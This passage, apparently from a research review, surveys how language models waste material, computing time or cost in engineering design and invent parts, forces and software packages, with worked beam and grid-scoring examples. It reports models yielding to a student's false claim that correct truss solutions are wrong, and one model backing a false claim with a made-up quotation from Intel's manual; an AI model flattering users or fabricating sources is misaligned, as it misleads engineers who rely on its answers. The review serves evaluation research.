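The loose budget, on the other hand, makes it unfair to read the 40% as Gemini's best attempt at economy. The prompt set a $50,000 limit but did not ask for the cheapest bridge, so it gave little reason to save. Gemini spent about a third of the budget, so it didn't simply fill it, but the 40% still comes from a task where cost hardly mattered.

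The strict budget doesn't show how much excess material models use either, because a legal bridge can't cost more than the limit and so its ratio can never exceed 1. The drop in success does suggest that many of these models struggle to economise even when they have to, though each model made only one run per level under each budget, so some of the difference will be chance. A better test would ask for the cheapest working bridge, with no limit, and compare the result with a proven optimum. It would also need to include newer models, as Zhao and colleagues tested neither GPT-6-Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5, which both did so well on the flawed twins.

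### Parts designed to a safety factor

In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) gave four models the supports, forces and available space for an aluminium part, and asked for a design with a safety factor between 2 and 5 and as little volume as possible. A finite-element solver checked each design, and the models could revise it up to ten times. For comparison, Berger and colleagues also ran the task without the solver, giving the models feedback only on how the part looked.

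| Model | Over-built without solver | Under-built without solver | Over-built with solver | Under-built with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Without the solver, the models tended to use too much material. The sample was only 27 designs, and the percentages work out to 17 over-built (a safety factor above 5), 4 under-built (below 2) and 6 in the target range. Berger and colleagues had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

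With the solver, 49 of 83 designs landed in the range. Even then, the average safety factor was between 4.0 and 5.0, depending on the model, although the task was to minimise volume and a factor of 2 would have been enough. The models seem to have treated the range as the target, and they didn't trim designs much further once they were inside it. Solver feedback can still save some material. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) fed solver results and building-code violations back to their models and report a saving of about 5.8% alongside better compliance.

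The amount of excess material these safety factors imply depends on how a part is loaded. The strength of a rod under tension is proportional to its cross-section, so a rod with a safety factor of 5 contains 2.5 times as much metal as one with a factor of 2. The strength of a plank in bending grows with the square of its thickness, so the same increase in safety factor takes only √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as much wood.

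### Part counts in BuildArena

Some studies count parts without pricing them. In *BuildArena*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had nine models build vehicles, bridges and rockets in Besiege, a construction game with simulated physics. Each model attempted each task 64 times. A bridge had to span a gap and carry a load that increased until the bridge failed.

On the easiest bridge task, GPT-5 used the most parts, 40.1 on average, and had the highest success rate, 85.9%. Claude 4 used 8.0 parts and succeeded 7.8% of the time. Among the models in between, using more parts didn't always go with a higher success rate. Grok-4 succeeded in 46.9% of its attempts with 18.7 parts, while GPT-4o used 36.8 parts and succeeded in 40.6%. Grok-4's bridges also carried more, with an average maximum load of 211 in the game's units against 181 for GPT-4o. Dividing load by parts gives about 11 for Grok-4, 8 for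 GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-4o.

On the hardest bridge task, GPT-5's average rose to 115.6 parts and its success rate fell to 10.9%. Seed-1.6 averaged 68.8 parts and succeeded in 3.1% of attempts. The other seven models never succeeded.

None of this shows that GPT-4o's bridges contained surplus material. The averages include failed attempts, so a low part count may just mean an unfinished bridge. The score also rewards carrying a heavier load, so adding parts to a bridge that already stands can still raise the score. Xia and colleagues use the part count only to describe how complex a structure is. They use "cost" to mean the amount of text a model generates and the number of requests it makes. Generating more text didn't guarantee success either, since the best structures often came from moderate amounts and many failures came from very large amounts.

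They did find that models built much more intricate structures from the same set of parts when the prompt stressed complexity and visual elaborateness. The amount of material in a design therefore depends at least partly on what the user asked for, so anyone testing for wastefulness has to tell the model clearly that waste counts against its answer.

### Weight compared with an optimum

The cleanest way to measure excess material would be to ask a model to design a truss whose lightest safe design is known, then divide the weight of the model's design by that of the lightest one. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) has tasks close to this. In one, an AI agent minimises the weight of a flat truss with 45 bars, subject to limits on stress and movement. In another, it chooses sections for a tower with 284 members. A separate finite-element program calculates the weight and checks the limits, so an agent can't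 improve its score by misreporting them. To get excess ratios, someone would have to divide each weight by that of the best known design.

Other recent work on structural design doesn't measure material use. *A Lightweight Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Concrete Barrier Design* (2026), for example, tests how well a barrier matches the specifications in the design drawings, but not how much material it uses or what it costs. A barrier with twice the necessary concrete could do well on this test if its dimensions stayed within the prescribed ranges.

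A design can fail a weight check without being too heavy. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.5 designed parts and revised them after each round of analysis. A pylon for an artificial leg passed only after a revision in which the model trimmed some mass but mostly added information that the checking program needed. Two other structures already had an acceptable mass and passed once the model reported it in the form the program expected. Counting all such failures as overweight designs would overstate how much excess material the models use.

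### Wasted simulation time

Models can also waste computing time, which engineers pay for. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that is missing for structures. The model must choose the setting that uses the least computing time and is still accurate enough. The researchers compare its choice with a near-minimum setting that they found by scanning the options.

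A typical setting is the resolution of the grid. A simulation divides space into cells, and smaller cells give a more accurate result but take longer to compute. Halving the width of the cells in a two-dimensional problem quadruples their number. Often the time step must also be halved, which makes the total computation eight times as large.

Cao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,643 tasks that allowed one guess. The tasks covered 11 simulators for fluids, solids and plasmas. Depending on the model, 45% to 62% of the guesses were accurate enough, and these used two to six times as much computation as the reference setting.

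The factor of six for simulations and the factor of 1.40 for bridges measure different kinds of mistake. In the two-dimensional example, making the cells 2.4 times too fine multiplies the computation by about six, because 2.4² ≈ 6. A bridge's cost rises only in proportion to the length of its members.

The waste was worst for familiar settings such as grid resolution, where models often found a value that worked but tended to pick a "safer" one than the task needed. They failed more often on unusual settings specific to one simulator, but when they succeeded, their choices were close to the least wasteful. More reasoning did not significantly help GPT-5.

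When models could run the simulation and try again, up to ten times, their success rate rose to between 66% and 81% on the 2,304 tasks of this kind. However, the attempts together cost on average 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as scanning through the values, which needs no model. Some models took tiny steps from an unnecessarily fine starting point. Others skipped intermediate resolutions to save money and got results that were not accurate enough. When Cao and colleagues used the model's guess as the starting point for a search algorithm, the success rate went up by 8.6%, but the cost doubled because the guesses were so cautious.

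Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessed right more often after seeing examples of earlier runs, whether or not the examples included costs. Its guesses became noticeably cheaper only when the examples included costs.

### Costly materials

A part can also be too expensive without being too big. If steel would do, a titanium part of the same size has a high excess ratio. In *Safer by Design*, a post for the research arm of the software company Autodesk, Grandi (2025) reports that language models strongly prefer "exotic" materials like titanium and composites, even for products where cost or mass production makes them impractical.

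The published data are less clear. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, Grandi, Patawari Jain and colleagues (2024) asked 136 people experienced in choosing materials to score nine materials from 0 to 10. The questions combined four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a spacecraft component, an underwater component and a sports helmet) with four requirements (low weight, high strength, heat resistance and corrosion resistance). The researchers then asked GPT-4, Mixtral and MechGPT, a model with extra training on mechanics, the same questions.

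The models' scores don't show a bias towards expensive materials. All three models scored titanium and composites highest, but so did the experts, whose median score for each was 8. The requirements didn't include cost, and titanium is a good answer to a question about strength or corrosion. The models also tended to give materials higher scores than the experts did, especially steel and plastics, which are mostly cheap.

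The survey results show that some models' scores depended too little on the product. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 in almost every scenario, including both a kitchen grip and a spacecraft. The experts' scores for each material varied far more, although some of that variation came from disagreement among the experts. A model that rates titanium equally highly for every job could easily recommend it for a kitchen utensil, which would be just as wasteful whether or not the model prefers expensive materials. All three models are now old, and a repeat of the survey with newer ones would need to include cost as a requirement.

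## Which parts, supports and forces do models invent?

Some model answers depend on things that do not exist, such as a part number no manufacturer uses. Others depend on a support or force that is not in the problem, such as an imaginary bracket under a bookshelf. Models also add real parts that have no purpose. The best-measured inventions are made-up software packages. For forces and hardware, most studies give examples but do not report how common they are.

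### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as npm for JavaScript. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil as written. Some required mathematically impossible algorithms, and others required a package or feature that does not exist.

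One request named an npm package, dotenv-vault-lite, that nobody has published. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an install command, a list of configuration options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least often overall, accepted another fake package and attributed it to Microsoft.

The table shows how often models wrote code or advice that relied on the fake item.

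| What the request named | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package | 63% | 50% |
| Java feature | 33% | 15% |

The npm figure comes from only 12 requests, which produced about 200 replies. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, models accepted the misspelled name only 14% of the time. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary.

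Larger models hallucinated on 32% of requests involving theoretical impossibilities, against 84% for the smallest models. For fake npm and Rust packages together, the rate fell only from 100% in the smallest models to 85% in the larger ones. A model can work out that an algorithm is impossible, but probably not whether somebody has published a package with a sensible name.

### Accepting a fake name or making one up

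These percentages measure how often a model accepts a fake name that the user supplies, not how often it makes one up unprompted. Dasu and colleagues' comparison set of 91 ordinary, solvable requests is a better guide to unprompted hallucination. Models hallucinated in 70 of 1,547 replies to these requests, or about 5%. In one reply, MiniMax-M3 called methods that Java's standard library does not have.

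A model's rate of accepting fake packages can be very different from its rate of hallucinating on solvable requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted all 22 fake npm and Rust packages but did not hallucinate on any of the solvable requests. An engineer who mistypes a sensor's part number in a request therefore takes a different risk from one who asks the model to suggest a sensor.

It is unclear how far the software rates carry over to hardware. They range from 33% to 94% within software alone, and all 17 models were open-weight, so the strongest closed models may do better. One hardware request told models to rely on a processor writing 64 bytes in a single indivisible step, which Intel does not guarantee. Sixteen of the 17 complied, and gpt-oss-120b supported the claim with a made-up quotation from Intel's manual, which is much like inventing a value and attributing it to a datasheet.

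Invented hardware is probably harder to catch than invented software. Of the hallucinated software packages and features, 77% would have caused an error when someone tried to install, import or call them. A made-up part number in a bill of materials (the list of parts to buy) may cause no trouble until someone tries to order the part. *pcbGPT* (2026) also points out that software is abundant in training data, while circuits that combine microcontrollers, sensors and power supplies often have no simulation model for testing them.

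Models can also give a real name that belongs to something else. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a Python package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the real pywfm is a machine-learning tool. Similarly, a part number for the wrong component would pass a simple catalogue search because the number exists.

### Circuits and circuit boards

Evidence on circuits is closer to hardware, but it doesn't show how often models invent parts. A netlist is a text file that lists a circuit's components and where each one connects. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for 150 netlists and ran them in ngspice, a circuit simulator. 79 netlists failed, and 23 of those named a subcircuit that they never defined.

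The missing subcircuit was most often an operational amplifier, a real and very common component. The simulator needs a description of how the amplifier behaves, and the netlist referred to one that was missing. An engineer could probably repair many of these files by adding a standard description, so these errors are less serious than references to a chip that doesn't exist.

In *HWE-Bench*, Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) gave six models 300 circuit-board designs to complete, along with datasheets for real components. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but only 8.15% of its designs were fully correct. The datasheets left the models little reason to invent parts, so the errors that Qiu and colleagues describe are mostly in the wiring.

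Many of these errors involved pins that can do several jobs but only one at a time, such as a microcontroller pin that can serve as a digital output or an analogue input. Models sometimes connected one pin to several circuits that needed it for different jobs, so the design relied on more pins than the chip has. In a soldering-station design, a model wired the control terminal of a power transistor to a smaller transistor in one module and directly to the microcontroller in another. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often this kind of error occurred.

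Circuit simulation may not detect such problems. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulation starts from a netlist that is assumed to be correct, so it cannot check whether the chosen chip is suitable or whether the pins in the netlist match those on the real package.

### Forces and supports absent from the problem

In statics, the study of structures at rest, the usual first step is to draw a free-body diagram, a sketch of one part with every force acting on it. If a language model adds a force that isn't there, the equations based on the diagram will balance the wrong set of forces.

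Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, tested GPT-4o and o1-preview. They report that the models introduced nonexistent forces when solving trusses, and did so more often when the prompt included an image, but they give no counts. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, list nonexistent forces among the common errors of language models in statics. They cite the 2025 study, but give its title and authors incorrectly.

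They built a customised version of ChatGPT with detailed instructions for statics problems. One of its answers included a compressive force in a rope, which is impossible because a rope can only pull. The customised version was better than the standard models at recognising that a roller support can't provide a horizontal force. Including such a force in effect replaces the roller with a stronger support.

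Models can also leave out parts of a structure. When GPT-4o redrew a truss from an image, it omitted three members, BD, BE and DE. The original truss has six joints, each with one equation for horizontal forces and one for vertical forces, which makes 12 equations. The forces in its nine members and the three support forces make 12 unknowns. The truss therefore has no spare members, and removing even one would turn it into a mechanism that can fold.

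Some impossible forces come from wrong calculations about real supports rather than from invented structures. In one problem, a 6 m beam had supports at 2 m and 6 m and a total load of 40 kN spread over its first 2 m. The load sits to the left of both supports, so it tips the beam to the left, and the right-hand support, which could pull down, has to hold the beam down with a force of 10 kN. GPT-4o and o1-preview both had that support pushing up, by 30 kN and 10 kN respectively. Each model's support forces added up to the correct total of 40 kN, but the beam would have rotated.

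Newer models do much better on trusses. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 truss problems with diagrams. Scores ranged from 64.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 97.0% for GPT-6-Astra. The benchmark graded only final answers, so it didn't count invented forces. However, an extra force in the equations would usually make the answer wrong, and GPT-6-Astra got only six problems wrong, so it probably invented few forces. Nobody has sorted the weaker models' errors by cause.

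Some of these models still gave in to false claims from the user, much as the coding models accepted fake packages. Apostolakis and colleagues showed each model a correct solution with a message from a student who insisted that it was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50.0%. When they rejected it, the models almost always stated that the work itself was wrong. The study didn't compare these results with responses to a neutral question, so some of the models may be too ready to find mistakes even when the user doesn't claim there is one.

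### Why an invented support passes a strength check

A strength check relies on a calculated stress, which depends on where the supports are. For an evenly loaded shelf resting on a ledge at each end, the largest bending moment is

M = wL²/8,

where w is the load per metre and L is the distance between the ledges. A rigid bracket under the middle divides the shelf into two spans of length L/2. The largest moment is then

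M = w(L/2)²/8 = wL²/32,

which is a quarter of the original value. The stress also falls to a quarter. If the model calculates a safety factor of 2 with an imaginary bracket, the real shelf has a safety factor of 0.5 and will break.

A model can also get the supports wrong without adding a part. If it treats the ends of the shelf as rigidly clamped when they only rest on the ledges, it calculates the largest moment as wL²/12 instead of wL²/8. This is a third too low, so a calculated safety factor of 1.2 is really 0.8. A reader looking for an extra bracket would miss the error, because it shows only in the 12 in the formula.

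Running a solver doesn't help if the model includes the invented support in the solver's input, because the solver will correctly calculate the behaviour of a structure that nobody can build. Hedayati Pirouzan demonstrates the same problem with a circuit of two equal resistors that should divide 5 V in half. With one end of the lower resistor left unconnected, ngspice gave 5.00 V instead of 2.50 V, without an error or warning, because 5.00 V was correct for the netlist it received.

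In a version of the test where gpt-4o-mini filled in a structured list of components and could repair errors, 16 of the 150 circuits ran without an error message even though a separate check found a structural fault. Twelve of those 16 contained exactly the requested components but had an unconnected terminal.

A check can catch an invented support only if it takes the supports from the problem rather than from the answer. PolyBridgeBench does this with its fixed anchor points. The same applies to anything else the problem fixes, such as the cells that Gemini 2.5 Pro overwrote in SPhyR, a test about placing material on a grid.

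### Real parts with no purpose

Models sometimes make a design more complicated when they should reject it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on more than 100 questions about production systems and product design. It reports that models tended to expand the use case and give a more complex answer instead of a simple "no", which led to errors, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

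Suppose someone asks whether a particular production line can make a product that needs curing, and the line has no oven. A model that answers "yes, with a curing oven after the second station" has changed the question. This could be useful advice if the user is free to buy an oven, but if the question was about the existing line, the oven is an invented structure.

Heesch and colleagues also tested whether models would object to absurd designs, including some with overpowered motors. They asked each question several times and scored only the worst answer, from 0 for wrong to 1 for the work of a senior engineer. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.25, GPT-4o 0.38 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 0.63. The test had only 20 questions across five categories of design, so each average probably covers about four questions. All four models are now old.

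An earlier experiment shows the same habit when a model designs a physical device. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 48-hour contest the researchers held in 2023 to build a machine that fires a foam dart as far as possible. Five student teams made their own decisions. On a sixth team, ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4) made all the decisions and two people built what it described.

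ChatGPT settled on a spring held back by a pin. It first suggested releasing the pin with an electromagnet, which turned out to be too weak, and then with a geared motor that wound in a fishing line. Ege and colleagues point out that a person could have pulled the pin by hand. ChatGPT also suggested a second motor to compress the spring. The two builders told the organisers that they were embarrassed by what they were making.

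Still, the machine worked despite its needless complexity, and came second of six with a shot of 14.8 m against the winner's 37.7 m. Such complexity isn't unique to language models, as one student team also used a motor to pull a pin, although it may have got the idea from seeing ChatGPT's design in the shared workshop.

The motors were real and the rules allowed them, so they were surplus parts rather than hallucinations. The same is true of an unnecessary filtering step in one EngDesign answer. ChatGPT came closer to inventing a part when it told the builders to run ropes through pulleys at the top of the frame, because it had not mentioned any pulleys before.

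### Redundancy and invention

Engineers often add parts that a structure can do without in normal use. For example, adding a diagonal to the six-joint truss could let it survive the loss of some of its members. The extra diagonal is not invented, because it appears in the drawing, adds to the cost and carries load. Whether it is useful or wasteful depends on whether the design has to withstand such a loss.

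The imaginary bracket is different because it adds strength only in the calculation. If the problem allows a bracket, the model can add one to the drawing and the parts list, so that a checker can test and price the design. If the problem allows only the ledges as supports, the design can't include a bracket, even at extra cost.

A model can also invent a reason for including a real part. Suppose it adds a second bracket "because the specification requires a backup support", but the specification has no such requirement. The bracket may be sound, but the requirement is a hallucination. The invented requirement can also be expensive, because a reader who believes it has no reason to remove the bracket.

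Deleting everything that looks redundant is also unsafe. Some chips have several ground pins that seem to do the same job, but the design has to connect all of them. Qiu and colleagues found that models often left out or miswired these pins.

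## How can a wasteful answer be told from a wrong but cheap one?

Cost alone can't show whether a cheap design is clever or wrong. A beam with half the steel of the reference design costs half as much whether it holds or collapses. A checker can tell the two apart in three steps, taken in this order:

1. Check that the answer uses only what the problem allows. The supports, loads, materials and limits must come from the problem statement, not from the answer.
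2. Test whether the design meets every requirement, by calculation or simulation.
3. Compare its cost with that of a reference design.

An answer that fails one step is rejected before the next. Checking that the supports can be built comes before the strength test, because a design could otherwise pass that test by relying on an impossible support. The cost comparison comes after the strength test, since otherwise some of the winning designs would collapse.

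An invented load should be judged less harshly than an invented support. The checker can replace the invented load with the true one and test the same beam, so the design may still be sound. An invented support is part of what holds the design up, so the answer fails as written.

### Five answers to one beam problem

Suppose a problem asks for the lightest steel beam that can span 6 m, resting on a support at each end. The beam carries 20 kN per metre, including its own weight. The steel yields (starts to stretch permanently) at 250 MPa, and the required safety factor is 1.5. A floor keeps the beam from buckling sideways, and the problem sets no limit on sag. The beam must be one of the 21 I-shaped sections in British Steel's *IPE sections* (2026), a table of standard sizes.

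The largest bending moment, halfway along the beam, is

wL²/8 = 20 × 6² ÷ 8 = 90 kN m.

The stress it causes is the moment divided by the section modulus, a measure of how well the shape of a cross-section resists bending. With a safety factor of 1.5, the stress may not exceed 250 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 167 MPa, so the beam needs a section modulus of at least

90 kN m ÷ 167 MPa ≈ 540 cm³.

An IPE 270 (a section 270 mm deep) has a section modulus of only 429 cm³. The next size up, the IPE 300, has 557 cm³. Mass and section modulus both rise with every size in the table, so the IPE 300 is provably the lightest section there that works, though another range of sections might include a lighter one.

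The table compares it with four other answers a model might give. The excess ratio here is the mass of each answer's beam divided by the mass of the IPE 300.

| Answer | Mass (kg/m) | Calculated stress (MPa) | Safety factor | Excess ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPE 500 | 90.7 | 47 | 5.3 | 2.15 | Works, with surplus steel |
| IPE 300 | 42.2 | 162 | 1.55 | 1.00 | Works (reference design) |
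| IPE 270 | 36.1 | 210 | 1.19 | 0.86 | Under-sized |
| IPE 200 | 22.4 | 464 | 0.54 | 0.53 | Under-sized |
| IPE 200 with an invented column at mid-span | 22.4 | 116 | 2.2 | 0.53 | Rejected at step 1 |

The IPE 500 is the wasteful answer. A model could reach it by inventing a load of 60 kN/m and doing the arithmetic correctly. That load would give a moment of 270 kN m and a required section modulus of 1,620 cm³, and the IPE 500 is the lightest section that provides it. The beam passes the strength test under the true load, and the invented load appears only in the working.

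The IPE 270 is probably the easiest of the cheap answers to mistake for a saving. It would stand, because its stress of 210 MPa is below the yield stress, but its safety factor is 1.19 instead of 1.5. The IPE 200 would collapse, because even if the steel yielded through the full depth of the section, the beam could resist a moment of only about 55 kN m, well short of the 90 kN m it has to carry.

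With a column under the middle, the same IPE 200 looks better than the reference. The largest moment falls to 22.5 kN m and the calculated safety factor rises to 2.2. The column would carry 75 kN of the 120 kN total load, but the answer's cost doesn't include it. The problem provides supports only at the ends, so the checker rejects this answer at the first step. The row above it in the table gives the results without the column.

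If the problem did allow a column, the checker would have to add the column and its footing to the cost. The reference would also change, because the beam would need a section modulus of only 135 cm³. An IPE 180 provides that at 18.8 kg/m, so an IPE 200 would be slightly heavier than necessary.

Adding a requirement also changes the reference. If the problem limited the sag to 1/360 of the span, or 16.7 mm, the IPE 300 would fail, because it sags by about 19 mm when the stiffness of steel is taken as 210 GPa. The next size, the IPE 330, sags by 13.5 mm and would become the reference, which lowers the excess ratio of the IPE 500 from 2.15 to 1.85. A checker who forgot the sag limit would overstate the waste and accept a beam that fails.

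### The excess ratio and its logarithm

The excess ratio, R, is a ratio of costs, but mass can be used instead of cost when everything is made of the same steel. Optimisation researchers often report this as an optimality gap, R − 1, which is 115% for the IPE 500. When they don't know the optimum, they may compare with a lower bound, a cost that no working design can go below.

The plain ratio is awkward to average. All possible overspending lies between 1 and infinity, while all possible underspending is squeezed between 0 and 1. One answer at twice the reference cost and one at half of it average 1.25, which looks like overspending, although the two errors are equal and opposite. The logarithm treats them evenly:

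signed excess = log₂ R.

A signed excess of +1 means twice the reference cost, 0 means the same cost and −1 means half. The IPE 500 has a signed excess of +1.10, the IPE 270 −0.23 and the IPE 200 −0.91. A logarithmic scale also suits rough estimates of physical quantities, because an estimate ten times too high is about as bad as one ten times too low.

Using the logarithm of the cost ratio also limits how much a single absurd answer affects the average. If nine designs cost the same as the reference and a tenth costs 20 times as much, the average ratio is 2.9. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.35.

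A small positive excess is not a serious fault. Steel sections come in fixed sizes, and the step from an IPE 300 to an IPE 330 adds 16% to the mass, an excess of +0.22. A model that adds one size as a safety margin makes a much smaller mistake than one that picks an IPE 500.

A ratio below 1 is a real saving only if the second step shows that the design works, in which case the reference was not the cheapest possible design. The IPE 270 is 6.1 kg/m lighter than the IPE 300, but this is not a saving because the beam needs that steel to reach the required safety factor.

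Averaging can hide the difference. Suppose a model answers the beam problem twice, once with an IPE 500 and once with an IPE 200. The IPE 500 has more than twice the steel it needs, and the IPE 200 would collapse. Yet their average signed excess is about +0.10, equivalent to 7% more steel than the reference, which would be an excellent result for a single real beam.

The average should therefore cover only feasible designs. Failed designs need a separate measure, usually how far they violate a constraint. The stress is 1.26 times the permitted value in the IPE 270 and 2.8 times in the IPE 200. These ratios distinguish a near miss from a collapse, which the beam's mass doesn't do reliably.

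### SPhyR's grids

A benchmark that requires using as little material as possible should suit the three steps. *SPhyR* (Siedler, 2026) is one such benchmark, based on topology optimisation (deciding where material should go) on a 10 by 10 grid. Cells marked L carry the load, usually along the top, and cells marked S are supports, usually along the bottom. The model has to fill the open cells, marked V, without a solver or any other tool.

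The smallest of the 1,296 tasks hide one, five or ten random cells of a finished design. Others hide one or three whole rows or columns, and the largest leave the full space between load and supports open. In the easy version, the model fills each open cell with 1 (solid) or 0 (empty). In the hard version, it gives each open cell a density from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The model is prompted to use as little material as it can while keeping the structure stable, and to return only the completed grid.

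A topology-optimisation program produced the reference designs. The 2025 version of the benchmark graded answers by whether the whole grid matched these designs exactly and by how many of the open cells matched. It included sample answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

Siedler found that the models could often fill in a cell or two from the surrounding pattern but did much worse on full grids. Some answers had disconnected islands of material, some had dense blocks placed without regard to where the forces would go, and some left out a connection needed to carry the load. So the models produced both over-built and under-built designs on the same benchmark, often with the same instructions.

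The printed answers to one hard full-grid task show how large the surplus could be. The total material, found by adding up the densities of all the cells, is 7.5 for the reference, 33.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer and 25.4 for GPT-4.1's, so the two answers use 4.5 and 3.4 times as much as the reference. Two answers to a single task can't establish a typical excess, and nobody has tested whether either design would meet a stated limit on stress or movement.

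GPT-4.1's design is also oddly distributed. It has 5.6 units of material in the row just below the load and only 1.2 in the row above the supports, although the whole load has to pass through both. The solver treats the stiffness of a cell as proportional to the cube of its density, which penalises thinly spread material. By that rule, GPT-4.1's bottom row is only about 28% as stiff as the reference's, despite containing twice the material:

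- reference, one cell at 0.6: 0.6³ = 0.216
- GPT-4.1, two cells at 0.3 and six at 0.1: 2 × 0.3³ + 6 × 0.1³ = 0.060

The design as a whole may still be stiff enough, because its upper rows are so heavy. But a structure can have far too much material in total and still have too little in one place, and the total doesn't show that weak spot.

### Fixed cells

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall results in the 2025 version, but Siedler reports that it frequently changed parts of the grid that were already fixed. An answer that does this solves a different problem from the one in the prompt, so it fails the first of the three steps, however good the new design is.

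An exact-match score penalises these changes, since one altered cell anywhere in the grid spoils the match. In tasks with a single hidden cell, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the grid exactly 38% of the time in the 2025 version and 81% in the 2026 revision. Overwriting may partly explain the lower figure.

The tasks themselves caused some mismatches. In one task, the hidden cell was part of the load. The prompt required a number between 0 and 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put 0.2 there. The reference has an L in that cell, so no answer that followed the instructions could have matched. Several of the tasks with hidden cells or columns hide a load or support in this way.

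The 2026 revision added a separate validity check, but it covers only part of the first step. A grid is valid if it has the right shape and contains only permitted symbols and numbers. A model could add a support cell in mid-air and still pass, because S is a permitted symbol. Another new score counts such a change as three wrong cells instead of one. If the reference has 12 solid cells and an answer matches it except for one invented support, the answer loses 3/12 and still scores 0.75.

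### An empty grid that scores 0.85

An easy full-grid task shows a more basic flaw in comparing cells with a reference. The load covers five cells in the top row, and the supports cover six cells in the bottom row. All 80 cells in the eight rows between them are open. In the reference, 12 of those 80 cells are solid: three in each of the two rows below the load, and a column one cell wide through the remaining six rows.

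Suppose a model leaves every open cell empty. It gets the 12 solid cells wrong and the 68 empty ones right, so its share of matching cells is 68/80 = 0.85. If it fills them all instead, only 12 cells match and it scores 0.15. The score wrongly ranks the empty grid, which can't hold up anything, above the solid block, which wastes a great deal of material but connects the whole load to the supports.

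DeepSeek-R1 answered this task with something very like the solid block, filling row after row from edge to edge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew two thin legs under the ends of the load, joined by a bar at the bottom. The table shows how simple answers of these kinds would score. The "2025 score" is the share of open cells that match. The "2026 score", the revision's main measure, is 1 minus the ratio of wrong cells to material in the reference.

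| Answer | Solid cells | 2025 score | 2026 score | Material ÷ reference | Joins load to supports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| One straight column under the middle of the load | 8 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Empty grid | 0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Two straight legs under the ends of the load | 16 | 0.65 | −1.33 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Solid block | 80 | 0.15 | −4.67 | 6.67 | Yes |

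The two legs may well be a workable design that uses a third more material than the reference. They score worse than an empty grid because none of their 16 cells matches any of the reference's 12. Scoring by matching cells therefore lowers the scores of designs that differ from the reference as well as those that waste material.

The 2026 score gives the empty grid a more sensible value of zero, but it ranks the answers in exactly the same order because both scores count the same wrong cells. On the easy full grids, every model listed in the revision averaged below zero, from −25% down to −126%, so all of them did worse than a blank grid by this measure. On a reference with 12 solid cells, those averages would mean between 15 and 27 wrong cells. The models' structures were not necessarily useless, because a model that always drew two sound legs could score just as badly.

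Siedler also added measures of the structure itself. One checks whether material connects any part of the load to any support, which rules out the empty grid. Another compares the length and direction of the paths from the load to the supports with those in the reference. The solid block gets a full score on both because it connects everything and contains every path in the reference. Neither measure checks strength, and a cell with a density of 0.1 counts as a connection just like a solid one.

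Together, the connection check and the total material would come much closer to the three steps. The empty grid would fail the connection check, and the solid block would pass it but have a material ratio of 6.67. Neither the legs nor the block would lose points for looking different from the reference.

Even then, the single straight column would be hard to judge. It uses a third less material than the reference and still reaches from the load to the supports, but the prompt doesn't give the size of the load or the strength of the material, so the column could be either a saving or an under-sized design. The solver that made the references also solved a different problem. It looked for the stiffest arrangement of a fixed amount of material, while the models had to use as little material as possible. The solver ran for only ten steps, so its layouts are not proven optima even for its own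 problem.

Stating a load and a limit on movement would fix most of this. A solver could then test each grid as the model drew it, and the amount of material would matter only for grids that passed.

### Costs averaged over successes

Once a benchmark has tested each design, it can average the cost of the designs that work. This average is fair to a single answer but can mislead when used to compare models, because the average for a model that can solve only easy problems includes only those problems.

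In a hypothetical task with two bridge sites, the reference bridge costs $8,000 at the first and $30,000 at the second. Model A builds a working bridge at both, for $8,800 and $33,000. Model B spends $12,000 at the first site and fails at the second. B spends 36% more than A at the only site where both succeed, yet its average cost per working bridge is $12,000 and A's is $20,900, because B's average includes only the cheaper site.

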